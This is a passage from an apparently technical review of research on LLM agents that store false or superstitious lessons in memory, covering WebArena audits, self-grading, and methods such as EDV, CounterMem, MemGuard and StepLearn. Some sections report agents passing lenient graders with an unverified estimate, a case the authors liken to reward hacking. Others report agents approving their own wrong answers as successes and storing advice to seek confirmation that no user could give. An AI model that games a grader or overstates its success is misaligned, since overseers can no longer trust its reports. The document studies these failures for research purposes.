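In one of WebArena's map tasks, the agent has to find out whether one can drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page failed to show a route and displayed messages about JavaScript being unavailable. The agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's address and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere:

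$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2}\right) + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the latitudes, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the longitudes. The result was 21.7 km. The agent multiplied this by 1.3, because roads are not straight, and tried several average speeds, which gave driving times of about 17 to 40 minutes. It answered yes and explained that it had estimated the time.

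The grader checked only whether the answer contained the word "yes", so the agent passed. It then wrote a lesson saying that if the directions page fails, it should take the coordinates from the page or its address, calculate the straight-line distance and multiply it by about 1.2 to 1.4. It described this as a reliable fallback. In later map tasks the agent retrieved the lesson and estimated distances again. Some of those answers also passed, which reinforced the method in memory. The formula first appeared earlier in some runs than in others, by chance, and the earlier it entered the store, the more often the agent used it.

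The pass in Pittsburgh was weak evidence for the method because the question left so much room for error. The estimated route was about 28 km long, so "yes" would have been wrong only if traffic averaged less than about 28 km/h. The same estimate would be nearly useless for a task that requires the driving time in minutes. Estimating was sensible when the page had failed, and the agent said openly that it had done so. But the evidence doesn't support calling the method "reliable", so this is at least partly a case of an overly broad rule. Ye and colleagues liken it to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended.

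They did not measure how many tasks the agent failed because of the lesson. The agent passed 53.2% of the map tasks without memory and between 44.0% and 51.7% with it. Both memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, lowered the score in all three task orders. They found the formula in ReasoningBank's memories, but Agent Workflow Memory did no better on the map tasks, so the formula is unlikely to explain the whole drop. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the map score from 33.9% to 37.0%. An estimate may be better than giving up if the page really won't load, but the lesson does harm when it leads the agent to estimate a route it could have looked up by trying the page again.

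### Ambiguous tasks and a faulty grader

In another WebArena task, a user who grinds their teeth asks to see something that could help. The designers expected the agent to find a mouth guard on the shopping site. The agent gave general advice about teeth grinding without opening the shop, and it failed. Its lesson was to ask about symptoms, medications and dental history before giving medical guidance, which is reasonable advice for a dentist. The agent failed because it didn't search the shop, so the lesson misattributes the failure.

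In a third task, the agent was asked how much a customer had spent at the shop on April 19, 2023. It looked through all 37 orders, found none from that date and answered $0.00. The correct answer was 0, but the grader failed the agent because it treated "0.00" as a different number. The agent concluded that when an order is missing, it should look for other accounts, guest purchases and third-party marketplaces. An agent that follows this lesson will keep searching after it has the right answer. The earlier experiments used invented failures to provoke such errors deliberately, whereas this one arose by accident in a widely used benchmark.

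Many other memories recommended actions the agent could not take. Advice to get the user's confirmation appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs, although no user was there to reply. An agent that follows such advice may wait until its time runs out.

Ye and colleagues suspected that the model was writing these memories because it knew too little about the task and its environment. They therefore gave it the grader's criteria, reports of which clicks and text entries had failed, and instructions to leave out APIs, outside websites and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's score on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. The agent without memory still scored higher than both, at 54.8%.

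The researchers calculated that the extra information recovered 31% of the loss, and they don't know what caused the rest. That figure may overstate how much the information would help elsewhere, because the new instructions ruled out mistakes the researchers had already found in the same benchmark, and in ordinary work there is seldom a list of grading criteria to provide.

### Removing one entry at a time

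Reading a memory store can reveal how a false lesson arose, but not whether it lowered the agent's score. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured the effect on score by deleting claims. They examined four systems: Mem0, a general-purpose memory; ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice; and Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which turn past runs into written skills. DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through a series of tasks with each system. At a set point, the researchers froze the store and split its contents into single claims. They then ran the next ten tasks five times with the complete store and five times with one claim removed.

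For a claim $a$ in a store $\mathcal{A}$, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{I}(a)}\big[\mathrm{score}(t \mid \mathcal{A}) - \mathrm{score}(t \mid \mathcal{A} \setminus \{a\})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{I}(a)$ contains the later tasks in which the system would show that claim to the agent. Huang and Ma called a claim harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero. The table shows the share of harmful claims, averaged over three frozen stores for each system and type of task:

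| Type of task | Mem0 | ACE | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 11.7% | 20.2% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Survival predictions | 13.4% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| Software repairs | 12.5% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 26.0% |

If no claim had any effect, a test like this would still label about 2.5% of them harmful, so chance alone can't account for rates of 12% to 33%. But the five runs repeated the same ten later tasks, so the interval reflects variation between runs and not the choice of tasks. A claim that hurt performance on those tasks might help on others.

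The stores were still worth having. With the same model, all four systems scored higher than an agent without memory on all three types of task. Trace2Skill had the largest share of harmful claims on the database questions, yet it raised the average score there from 0.060 to 0.158. (A correct answer earns up to 1 point, less for each exploratory query.)

A harmful entry is not always superstitious. In individual cases, Huang and Ma found claims that relied on information the agent would not have later, did not fit the next tasks, or had gone out of date. The database changed its structure after the twentieth question. In their example of such a change, finished orders are labeled "completed" in the old version and "settled" in the new one. A note that finished orders are labeled "completed" would have been true when the agent wrote it but out of date after the change. If the note instead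 claimed that every version of the database uses "completed", it would be superstitious, because the agent had seen only one version.

The software repairs raise a similar problem because the researchers tested the agent's lessons on a different code library from the one it learned from. A lesson could be correct about the first library and still mislead the agent on the second. Tang and colleagues likewise found that many lessons improved performance on tasks close to their source but harmed it on tasks that only looked similar. Whether a lesson passes a deletion test could therefore depend on which tasks the agent does next.

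The test can also miss superstitious lessons. A pointless extra check may not lower the score measurably. A false lesson stored in several versions may also look harmless, because the agent can still read the others after one is deleted. If the store had contained the haversine method five times, deleting any one entry might have changed nothing. The 12% to 33% range is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of superstitious lessons. Huang and Ma did not count how many of the harmful claims had each cause, but they later designed an admission rule that holds back broad claims until there is further evidence.

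### Agents that grade their own work

The agents in WebArena had a grader, though it sometimes made mistakes. In ordinary use, an agent often has no answer key and has to judge its own success before it stores anything. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often agents that judge themselves store wrong answers as successes.

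Models answered factual questions and then graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4 mini approved 54%. The method for establishing the correct answers was not the same for every model, so these figures don't show which model grades itself most accurately.

How many of the stored successes are false also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent gets a share $e$ of its tasks wrong, and it approves a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its correct ones. The share of approved answers that are wrong is then

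$$w = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

An agent that approves 31% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones will have 4% false successes if it errs on a tenth of its tasks, but 76% if it errs on nine-tenths. The factual questions were very hard. In one set of 300 stored answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had approved 144, and only 15 of those were correct. (This means that it approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in that set, noticeably more than the 31% reported overall.)

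Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on the 1,534-question development set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. Before each question, the agent saw the four most similar past questions, with its queries and its own verdicts on them. It had approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones, and 42% of the queries stored as successes in its memory were wrong. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four retrieved examples was a wrong query marked as a success, and 61% when all four were.

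The researchers conclude that false successes in an agent's memory lead to more false successes. In their model, the agent's error rate rises with the share of false successes in its memory, and each new error can be stored as another false success. With the measured rates, the model predicts that false successes will level off at 45% of all stored successes, close to the observed 42%. The researchers calculate that the share would be 28% if stored false successes did not raise the error rate.

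That last figure is doubtful because it assumes that the agent would get only 32% of questions wrong if false memories did not mislead it. The same agent got 47.6% wrong with no memory. With that error rate and the same approval rates, the formula above gives 43% false successes even if the agent never reads any of them. Lenient grading can therefore explain the observed 42% without a feedback loop. The rise in errors from 32% to 61% may also partly reflect difficulty, since questions similar to ones the agent got wrong are probably harder than average. The researchers found the same pattern within each of three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still differ a good deal in difficulty.

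Changing only the labels gives better evidence of harm. A program looked for queries that had crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question, as can happen when an agent copies from an old example. It relabeled those memories as failures and left their contents unchanged. About 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with its own labels and 56.9% with the corrected ones. The false labels that the program caught lowered accuracy by nearly three percentage points, although this average comes from only two orderings of the questions. Memory with the agent's own labels still helped a little, even though more than four in ten of the memories labeled as successes were false.

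Asking another model to check the labels worked less well. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4's verdicts on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with the truth, and its errors tended to coincide with Haiku's. Unanimous verdicts from three models of the GPT-5.4 family were right just 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence did much better, with a correlation of 0.76.

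An earlier experiment suggests how much accurate labels are worth. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave agents based on GPT-4o mini a starting memory and varied which of their later runs went into it:

| What the agent added to memory | Questions about medical records | Driving decisions | Detection of network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
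| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues studied agents that stored complete examples instead of lessons in words. Agents that stored every new example did worse than agents that stored none, and on the driving task, even an agent that used a language model to filter new examples ended up worse than it started. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, errors included. To test whether the errors mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs in the retrieved driving examples with correct ones. Agents that had stored everything did better with the corrected examples, and the gap grew as the runs went on.

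### Why a deleted lesson can return

Deleting a false lesson doesn't remove its effects from the logs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can reproduce itself when an agent follows a false rule, the log records what it did, and a model that later reads the log infers the same rule again. In the map case, a developer could delete every memory that mentions the haversine formula and still have logs in which the agent estimates distances and passes. The paper reports associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but they could also arise because similar tasks lead to similar lessons.

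One study compared stores of raw logs, stores of lessons, and stores with both, using three models on three benchmarks. Raw logs beat lessons in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs. Adding lessons to the raw logs also lowered the score in seven. Some of these differences are small, and each is an average over only three runs, but they are in the same direction as the earlier result, in which ExpeL's agent lost most of its gain by learning from its own reflections.

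The effect of written lessons also depends heavily on the model. With Llama 4 Scout, ExpeL's method reduced success on the ALFWorld household tasks from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it raised success from 70.4% to 88.0%.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent that did best in seven of the nine combinations kept only raw logs, wrote new advice from them when a task called for it, and discarded the advice afterwards. A false rule therefore lasts for only one task unless the agent draws it from the logs again. The agent also learned from past results whether to write advice and what kind, so discarding the advice may not explain all of the improvement.

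### How much of the loss comes from luck

The audits show that false lessons arise in working systems and that some stored material lowers performance. They did not measure how much of the loss comes from luck. Nakayashiki could isolate luck by assigning each outcome, but an auditor usually has only one log of each source episode and cannot see how another try would have gone.

Repeated runs without memory do show how often success can depend on luck. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the agent without memory passed 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three runs and 43.3% all three times. So 22% of the tasks had mixed results, even though the agent had the same instructions each time and carried nothing over. The share was 24% on VisualWebArena and 28% on SCUBA. An agent can't tell from a single run whether a task is one of these or one it would always pass or always fail.

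A lesson from a task with mixed results can still be correct. An agent that fails one run in three may have clicked the wrong button in that run, in which case a warning about the button would be accurate and possibly useful. A lesson that explains why the agent was bound to succeed or fail would be wrong for 22% of the tasks, but that figure is not an estimate of how many lessons are false.

Separating luck from other causes would take two sets of reruns. An auditor would repeat each lesson's source task several times without the lesson, to learn how often the agent succeeds anyway, and then run later tasks with and without the lesson. Repeating the source tasks is cheap on a benchmark. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through all 812 WebArena tasks at about $25, so ten passes would cost around $250. Repetition is much harder in ordinary work, where an agent that has emailed a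 report to a firm's managers can't send it nine more times to measure its success rate.

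## Trials that compare several attempts before writing or keeping a lesson

A log of one attempt can't show how another would have gone, but a developer can often set up a comparison. The agent can repeat a task before any model writes a lesson from it, or replay one moment of a task with a stored item shown and then hidden. Researchers tried several such comparisons in 2026. All of them need extra work from a model, and most need extra runs.

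### Four attempts and two reviewers

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) worry in *Beyond Self-Reflection* about agents that make a mistake and then write a lesson defending it. In their example, the rules of a task forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent mistakenly concludes that its steps were out of order, so it stores a lesson that recommends reordering them and trying the forbidden payment again.

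The researchers call this a self-confirmation trap. The term covers only lessons that endorse an error the agent made, so a count of traps misses some superstitious lessons. For example, an agent may give up a good tool after a chance failure. This doesn't count as a trap because choosing the tool wasn't an error.

The EDV method (execute, distill, verify) divides the work among three models. Two of them each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third reads all four trajectories, along with the rules and the tools' responses, and proposes one to three lessons that state when they apply. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the program stores it only if both approve. If one of the other attempts had paid by gift card and succeeded, the third model could see that the order of the steps was not the problem.

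Comparing several attempts also helps separate bad luck from a real fault. Suppose all four attempts at a task use a tool that works 95% of the time. At least one attempt will fail in 19% of tasks, but in 92% of those tasks the other three will succeed. The model that writes the lesson then has evidence that the tool usually works. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they aren't if, for example, all four attempts run at the same time and the network drops out.

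Comparing four attempts can still mislead, as ExpeL's pairs can. If both models succeed 60% of the time and each makes two attempts per task, one will succeed twice while the other fails twice in about 12% of tasks by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tested the lessons on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Three people also judged lessons from the shop tasks without knowing which method had produced them:

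| Source of the lessons | Traps among stored lessons | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| Reflection on one attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts by one model | 11% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 85.1% |

The comparison between the two ReasoningBank rows comes closest to isolating the effect of extra attempts, because the same model performed the tasks in both. The trap rates are less certain than they look, because the paper doesn't report how many lessons each rate is based on.

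For one set of proposed lessons, the two reviewers showed little sign of sharing errors, which is a risk when models are similar. People judged 80% of these lessons correct. Of the wrong lessons, one reviewer approved 40% and the other approved 32%. Both approved 12%, close to the 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Of the lessons stored, 96.5% were correct, although the reviewers also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

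That is much better than the three GPT-5.4 models, whose unanimous verdicts were usually wrong. EDV's reviewers came from different model families and could consult the rules and the tools' responses, whereas the GPT-5.4 models judged hard factual questions.

Review improved the stored lessons more than the task scores. On shop tasks the agent had already seen during construction, EDV succeeded 88.6% of the time with reviewers and 87.1% without them. Adding two reviewers to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%. With one model in every role, EDV scored between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

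Wrong lessons did cause harm when the agent read them. Zhu and colleagues picked cases in which the search had returned a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the wrong lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. The figures were 30% and 55% without the lesson, and 20% and 65% with a corrected one. Since the agent made the error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, the wrong lesson accounts for only 20 of the 50 percentage points.

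Building the memory reportedly takes 1.85 times as many tokens as reflecting on a single attempt. That is surprisingly low for a method that runs each task four times, and the paper's account of its token counts doesn't explain it. A developer would be wise to budget for about four times as many tokens. The method also doesn't rerun the task with the new lesson, so a false lesson that fits all four logs can still enter the memory.

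### Pairing one model's failure with another's success

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares attempts at the same task, but uses nine models of very different sizes. The researchers built 557 simulated environments in which tools sometimes return errors, modeled on 24,510 errors collected from real runs. A model compares pairs of successful and failed attempts at each task, finds the first wrong step and writes a rule for recovering from it. The pairs for each environment must come from at least five tasks, which makes the rules less likely to reflect the quirks of one task. The process produced 1,170 rules.

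The researchers use these rules to create training examples for a small model, Qwen3-8B, rather than putting them in a memory store for the agent to read. A program restores the environment to its state just before the wrong turn, shows the model the rule and lets it continue. If the model completes the task, the program removes the rule from the text and keeps the continuation as a training example.

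Restoring the state makes this a fairer trial than restarting the task. But it lacks the baseline that Canale and Soulis used, a run that continues without the rule, so a useless rule can appear to work. The pairs have a weakness too, because when a large model succeeds and a small one fails, their logs differ in many ways besides the first mistake.

The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 before training and 53.6 for the best rival of similar size. On a benchmark with unreliable tools and users, it scored 29.1, up from 12.3. None of the reported ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) removes the pairing of successes with failures, so the gains don't show how much that comparison contributed.

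### Showing and hiding a stored item

A developer can also test an item already in memory by running the agent with and without it, as Huang and Ma did. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, define the effect of an item $m_i$ when the agent can already see a set of other items $S$:

$$\Delta_i(S) = V(e, S \cup \{m_i\}) - V(e, S)$$

Here $V(e,S)$ is the average result when the agent continues from the state $e$ of the environment with the items in $S$ in view. This is the same kind of counterfactual credit that reinforcement learning assigns to actions, applied to memory. An item's value depends on $S$.

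Two notes with the same content show why this matters. Suppose the weekly sales export works only with a new account code, and two notes in the store both give the code:

| Notes the agent sees | Exports that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Only the first | 90% |
| Only the second | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing either note from the full store changes nothing, because the other still contains the code. Each note therefore has an effect of 90% − 90% = 0, but a developer who deleted both for that reason would lose 50 percentage points. Adding either note to an empty memory has an effect of 90% − 40% = +50 points. Duplicates of a false lesson can hide its harm in the same way.

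Guo and colleagues therefore measured each item alongside different amounts of other material, from none to as much as the memory limit allowed. They made 1,041 comparisons in 45 of ALFWorld's household tasks. For each one, they restored the game to the same state and let the agent act once with the item and once without it. The item made no measurable difference in 86.9% of the comparisons. Items helped more after a failure, with an average effect of 0.176, compared with 0.029 elsewhere. An item's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its effect (a rank correlation of −0.011).

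The 86.9% probably overstates how many items are useless. A step scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was not allowed or repeated a failed action, and 0 otherwise. An item that led the agent to a better cupboard would score 0 unless that step finished the task. The researchers also ran each comparison only once. The game is deterministic, but when they repeated a full evaluation, up to 6% of the tasks ended differently because of small variations in the model's computation.

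Replaying every decision would be far too slow while the agent is working, so MemCredit uses a small program trained to predict an item's effect from features such as its age and its overlap with items already selected. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured effects on other tasks. Even so, with memory limited to 500 tokens, the agent completed 86.6% of 134 new household tasks when the program chose the items, compared with 65.7% with a keyword search. The best rival reached 82.8%, only five tasks fewer than MemCredit. In an online shopping test, MemCredit scored 0.612 against the same rival's 0.586 and used about a third as many memory tokens.

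Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing items one at a time can miss those that help only in combination. If one note holds a username and another holds the password, neither helps alone, so the program may pick neither. The items in these experiments were mostly pieces of the current episode, such as earlier observations and failed actions. The same formula applies to lessons from past tasks, but the predictions may not be as useful there.

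### Trying a different action from the same state

When an agent fails and writes that it should have done something else, it usually hasn't tried the alternative. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, have a program try it before storing the advice. After a failed action $a$ in state $s$, a model proposes up to four small changes. The program tests each changed action $a'$ from a copy of the same state and calculates the gain:

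$$\Delta(a') = U(H(s,a')) - U(H(s,a))$$

$H$ is the task's check, such as a set of software tests, and $U$ turns its result into a score from 0 to 1. The program can store a correction only if the gain is above 0.05.

In the paper's example, a user asks for people aged at least 18, but the agent's database query uses "age > 18", which leaves out 18-year-olds. The program tries "age >= 18" on the same data, and the check confirms that this gives a better result. The stored record contains both versions, their results and a condition that the request must include the boundary. If a later user asks for people strictly older than 18, the old correction would introduce an error, and the condition should prevent its use.

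A passing check supports a correction only for the data it covered. In a table of whole-number ages, "age > 17" would return the same people as "age >= 18". An agent that learned to subtract one from every limit in this way would wrongly include an item priced at 17.50 when asked for prices of 18 or more.

With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, CounterMem raised scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The researchers also removed or altered parts of the method on four kinds of task. The table shows the gain over the same agent without CounterMem, for a plain agent loop called ReAct and for Reflexion:

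| What the agent received | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Stored corrections that nobody had tested | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Tests of alternatives during the current task, with nothing stored | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Tested and stored corrections | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Tested corrections, deliberately given in the wrong situations | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Untested advice captured only about a quarter of the full gain. The corrections in the last row had all passed their tests but still did slight harm when they were used on the wrong task. Pu and colleagues also built tasks that looked like the originals but made the old correction wrong. Memory did harm in 11.8% of these cases with CounterMem and 27.6% with ReasoningBank. When the researchers deleted the stored conditions from CounterMem's records, its rate rose to 34.2%.

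The exact size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. In the same experiments, the plain agent's coding score fell from 48.7 to 38.1 when it generated extra candidate answers, which is hard to explain. The reported running costs also exclude the training of the program that decides when to use a record.

The method's larger limitation is that it needs a state it can copy and a check it can run. Databases, proofs and software tests offer both, but much office work does not. The sales agent could test an export on a copy of the database, but it has no similar way to test an email to the managers.

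### Rerunning a change before adopting it

A developer who tests a change only once can adopt it because of a lucky result. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measured this for skills, which are written procedures that an agent reads before a task. Skills that made the agent worse were 30.5% of all candidates but 62.1% of those accepted after a single run, although the uncertainty is wide enough that selection may have been no worse than picking at random. The score from a single run had almost no correlation with a skill's true quality (a rank correlation of 0.054). Having a model read the whole log did not solve the problem, perhaps because the model's own errors added to the noise.

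Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, varied both the number of test runs and the rule for accepting changes. One agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and a second agent revised the first agent's prompts, tools and control rules. These revisions are broader than lessons, but both begin with a model reading logs of past runs and proposing a fix.

When the researchers adopted every revision, with 100 test cases per round, success rose from 42% to 47% over a few rounds and then fell to 34% by the eighth. With five cases per round, it fell from 40% to zero within 20 rounds. A revision that had done well by luck stayed in place, and later revisions built on it.

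They then adopted a revision only if it solved more of the same test cases than the current version, and ran 30 rounds for each number of test cases. The original version solved 51% of tasks the revising agent never saw.

| Test cases per round | Revisions adopted | Success of the final version on separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 8 | 67% |

Only the series with 100 cases produced a clear improvement. This may be because a worse version is more likely to win by chance when there are fewer cases. If a revision lowers the true success rate from 41% to 31% and every outcome is independent, the worse version would still beat the better one in 25% of comparisons on five cases, but in only 6% on 100 cases.

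A lucky score can also block later improvements. In Wei and colleagues' published procedure, a newly adopted version keeps the score that got it adopted, and the next revision has to beat that score. With five cases, the agent adopted a revision in the third round that had solved two cases instead of one, then rejected all 27 later revisions. Measuring the current version again each round would remove this obstacle but double the number of runs.

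The larger test may have helped the revising agent propose better changes as well as judge them better, because the agent read 100 logs per round instead of five. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Each row of the table also reports only one series. Thirty rounds with 100 cases each take at least 3,000 runs, and each run lasts up to half an hour.

Rising scores are weak evidence that changes were made for the right reasons. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined a system in which coding agents edit their own code. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. In simulations, edits with an average effect of zero could produce similar rises in score just because the system favored the versions that scored best.

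Some designs use less compute by concentrating reruns where they are most useful. *StraTune* (2026) tests each revised skill on a few samples, rejects it if it breaks more than it fixes, and runs a larger test only on the skills that pass. *MedSkill-E$^{2}$* (2026), which concerns medical agents, runs every test task three times and keeps the original skill if there is a tie. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of luck within each task, but it doesn't show whether the skill works on other tasks.

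*EvoSkill v2* (2026) rejects gates and keeps every revision, relying on later attempts to reveal the bad ones. In its comparison runs, every rejection by two rival methods depended on two tasks or fewer, so another set of attempts could have reversed any of them. Validation scores ended higher than they began in all six of EvoSkill v2's runs, whereas scores fell in all of Wei and colleagues' series without a gate. The results may differ because EvoSkill v2's revising agent can see every earlier version and its results, so it can undo a change. No experiment has tested this explanation. A bad revision also still affects the agent's work until the agent reverses it.

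### Keeping a verdict's doubts with the lesson

An agent that cannot rerun a task can at least record how sure it was. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental successes among the experiences that mislead agents when stored in memory. In its system, a language-model verifier reads the log of each task and scores it from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would carry over to other tasks. If the scores are borderline or disagree, the verifier reads the log twice more, once focusing on evidence and once on risks.

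A lesson becomes active only if its overall score is at least 0.70 out of 1 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. Others may stay provisional, which keeps them out of ordinary searches. The system stores the score, the confidence, the verdict and its date with the lesson, and later uses them to rank search results, choose between conflicting lessons and retire weak ones.

MemGuard had the highest score in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. The researchers also tested a filter that used the verifier's verdict once and then discarded it. On WebArena's website tasks, the success rates were:

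| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

One-time filtering was the main source of the gain for three of the four models in this table, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is not the main source. Their conclusion fits the results on command-line tasks better: the filter added at most 1.3 points to ReasoningBank's score, and the complete system added another 1.5 to 2.8. The complete system also merges duplicates and resolves conflicts, so that additional gain doesn't come only from keeping the verdict.

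The verifier's judgments matched the researchers' own inspection in 83% to 86% of cases. In another check, the verifier wrongly accepted 60 experiences, and the later stages kept 38 of them from becoming active. But reading one log three times still gives only one outcome. If the sales agent skips its check of the totals and they happen to be right, the log shows a completed task with valid actions and gives the verifier little evidence of luck.

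A lesson also ranks higher in later searches after the agent uses it and succeeds, so a useless lesson can move up if the agent usually succeeds anyway. Its success record would be better evidence that the lesson helps if the system compared it with runs that did not use the lesson, or waited for later episodes to confirm a prediction specific to that lesson.

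## Trials of repeated confirmation before a lesson is kept

An agent that can't repeat a task can still test a lesson on the next similar task. If a lesson about one Friday's export is true, it should also hold for the next Friday's export, which the agent has to do anyway. Confirming lessons this way therefore requires few extra runs, but it takes time, and the lesson has to predict something definite.

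### A prediction fixed before the action

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of StepLearn, a system that works this way. StepLearn starts learning during an episode. After each action, a program looks for an informative change, such as a new page, an error, a reward or two steps in a row without progress. When it finds one, a small language model reads the step and may propose a lesson. The lesson must state when it applies, what to do, what observable effect should follow and what observation would contradict it.

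In one recorded episode, the agent was looking for a user's completed orders in an online shop and clicked the "My Account" link to reach the account area. The model had proposed this click and predicted that the page address would change and the task would move forward. It had listed an error message as evidence that would contradict the prediction.

StepLearn keeps two copies of each lesson. The agent can use one copy from its next step until the episode ends, when the program deletes it. The other becomes a candidate, hidden from the agent in later episodes while the program tests it.

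In a later episode, the agent chooses an action without seeing the candidate lesson. If the situation and the type of action match the lesson's, the program records the lesson's prediction before carrying out the action. It then compares the prediction with what happened and marks the result as support, contradiction or no verdict. Code makes this comparison, so a model can't reinterpret the prediction afterwards. Episodes that helped produce the lesson never count, and every other episode supplies at most one verdict, however often the agent clicks.

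If $n$ episodes have given a verdict and $n^+$ of them support the candidate, StepLearn promotes it when

$$n^+ \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n^+}{n} \ge 0.67$$

Two confirmations out of two are enough to keep a candidate lesson. Two out of three (0.667) falls just below the threshold, so a candidate with one early contradiction needs three out of four.

Hiding the candidate lesson matters because an agent tends to follow lessons it reads. If the agent then succeeds for other reasons, the success looks like evidence for the lesson, as it did for the distance formula in the map tasks. The rule is also stricter than ExpeL's votes, which a model can cast without new observations.

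Zhao and colleagues ran five rounds of 155 website tasks from WebArena-Lite and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The table shows average success rates, with EvoTest as the strongest rival:

| Agent and tasks | No learning between episodes | EvoTest | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, websites | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, household | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, websites | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
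| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, household | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

The model that writes the lessons accounted for about 4% to 6% of the cost of the GPT-5 mini runs, far less than repeating every task would cost.

The promotion rule's contribution is unknown because none of the main ablations removed only the confirmation requirement. They delayed learning until the end of the episode, withheld the copy meant for immediate use, or stopped removing promoted lessons that seemed unhelpful. Each change lowered the score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 8.0 percentage points. On the website tasks, the agent also saw up to two examples from earlier successful runs, which didn't have to pass the promotion rule.

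### Admitting observations and holding back inferences

Huang and Ma tested what happens without a waiting period. Their system, RIKA, makes only some claims wait. They designed it after finding that 12% to 33% of the claims stored by other systems were harmful.

In RIKA, a language model splits what the agent learned into single claims and compares each one with the environment's responses. If a response directly establishes a claim, RIKA admits it at once. For example, an agent that has inspected a database can immediately store the name of the column that holds order amounts. If a claim goes beyond what the responses establish, RIKA does not admit it yet. RIKA discards a claim that no response bears on, such as a claim that an index made a query faster when nothing in the log measured speed.

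RIKA updates its count for each claim $v$ after every batch of tasks, usually five:

$$e_j(v) = e_{j-1}(v) + c_j^+(v) - c_j^-(v)$$

Here $c_j^+$ and $c_j^-$ are the amounts of supporting and opposing evidence in batch $j$. A directly observed claim needs a count of one, and an inferred claim needs three. The source episode adds one to the count, so an inferred claim needs two more confirmations if nothing contradicts it.

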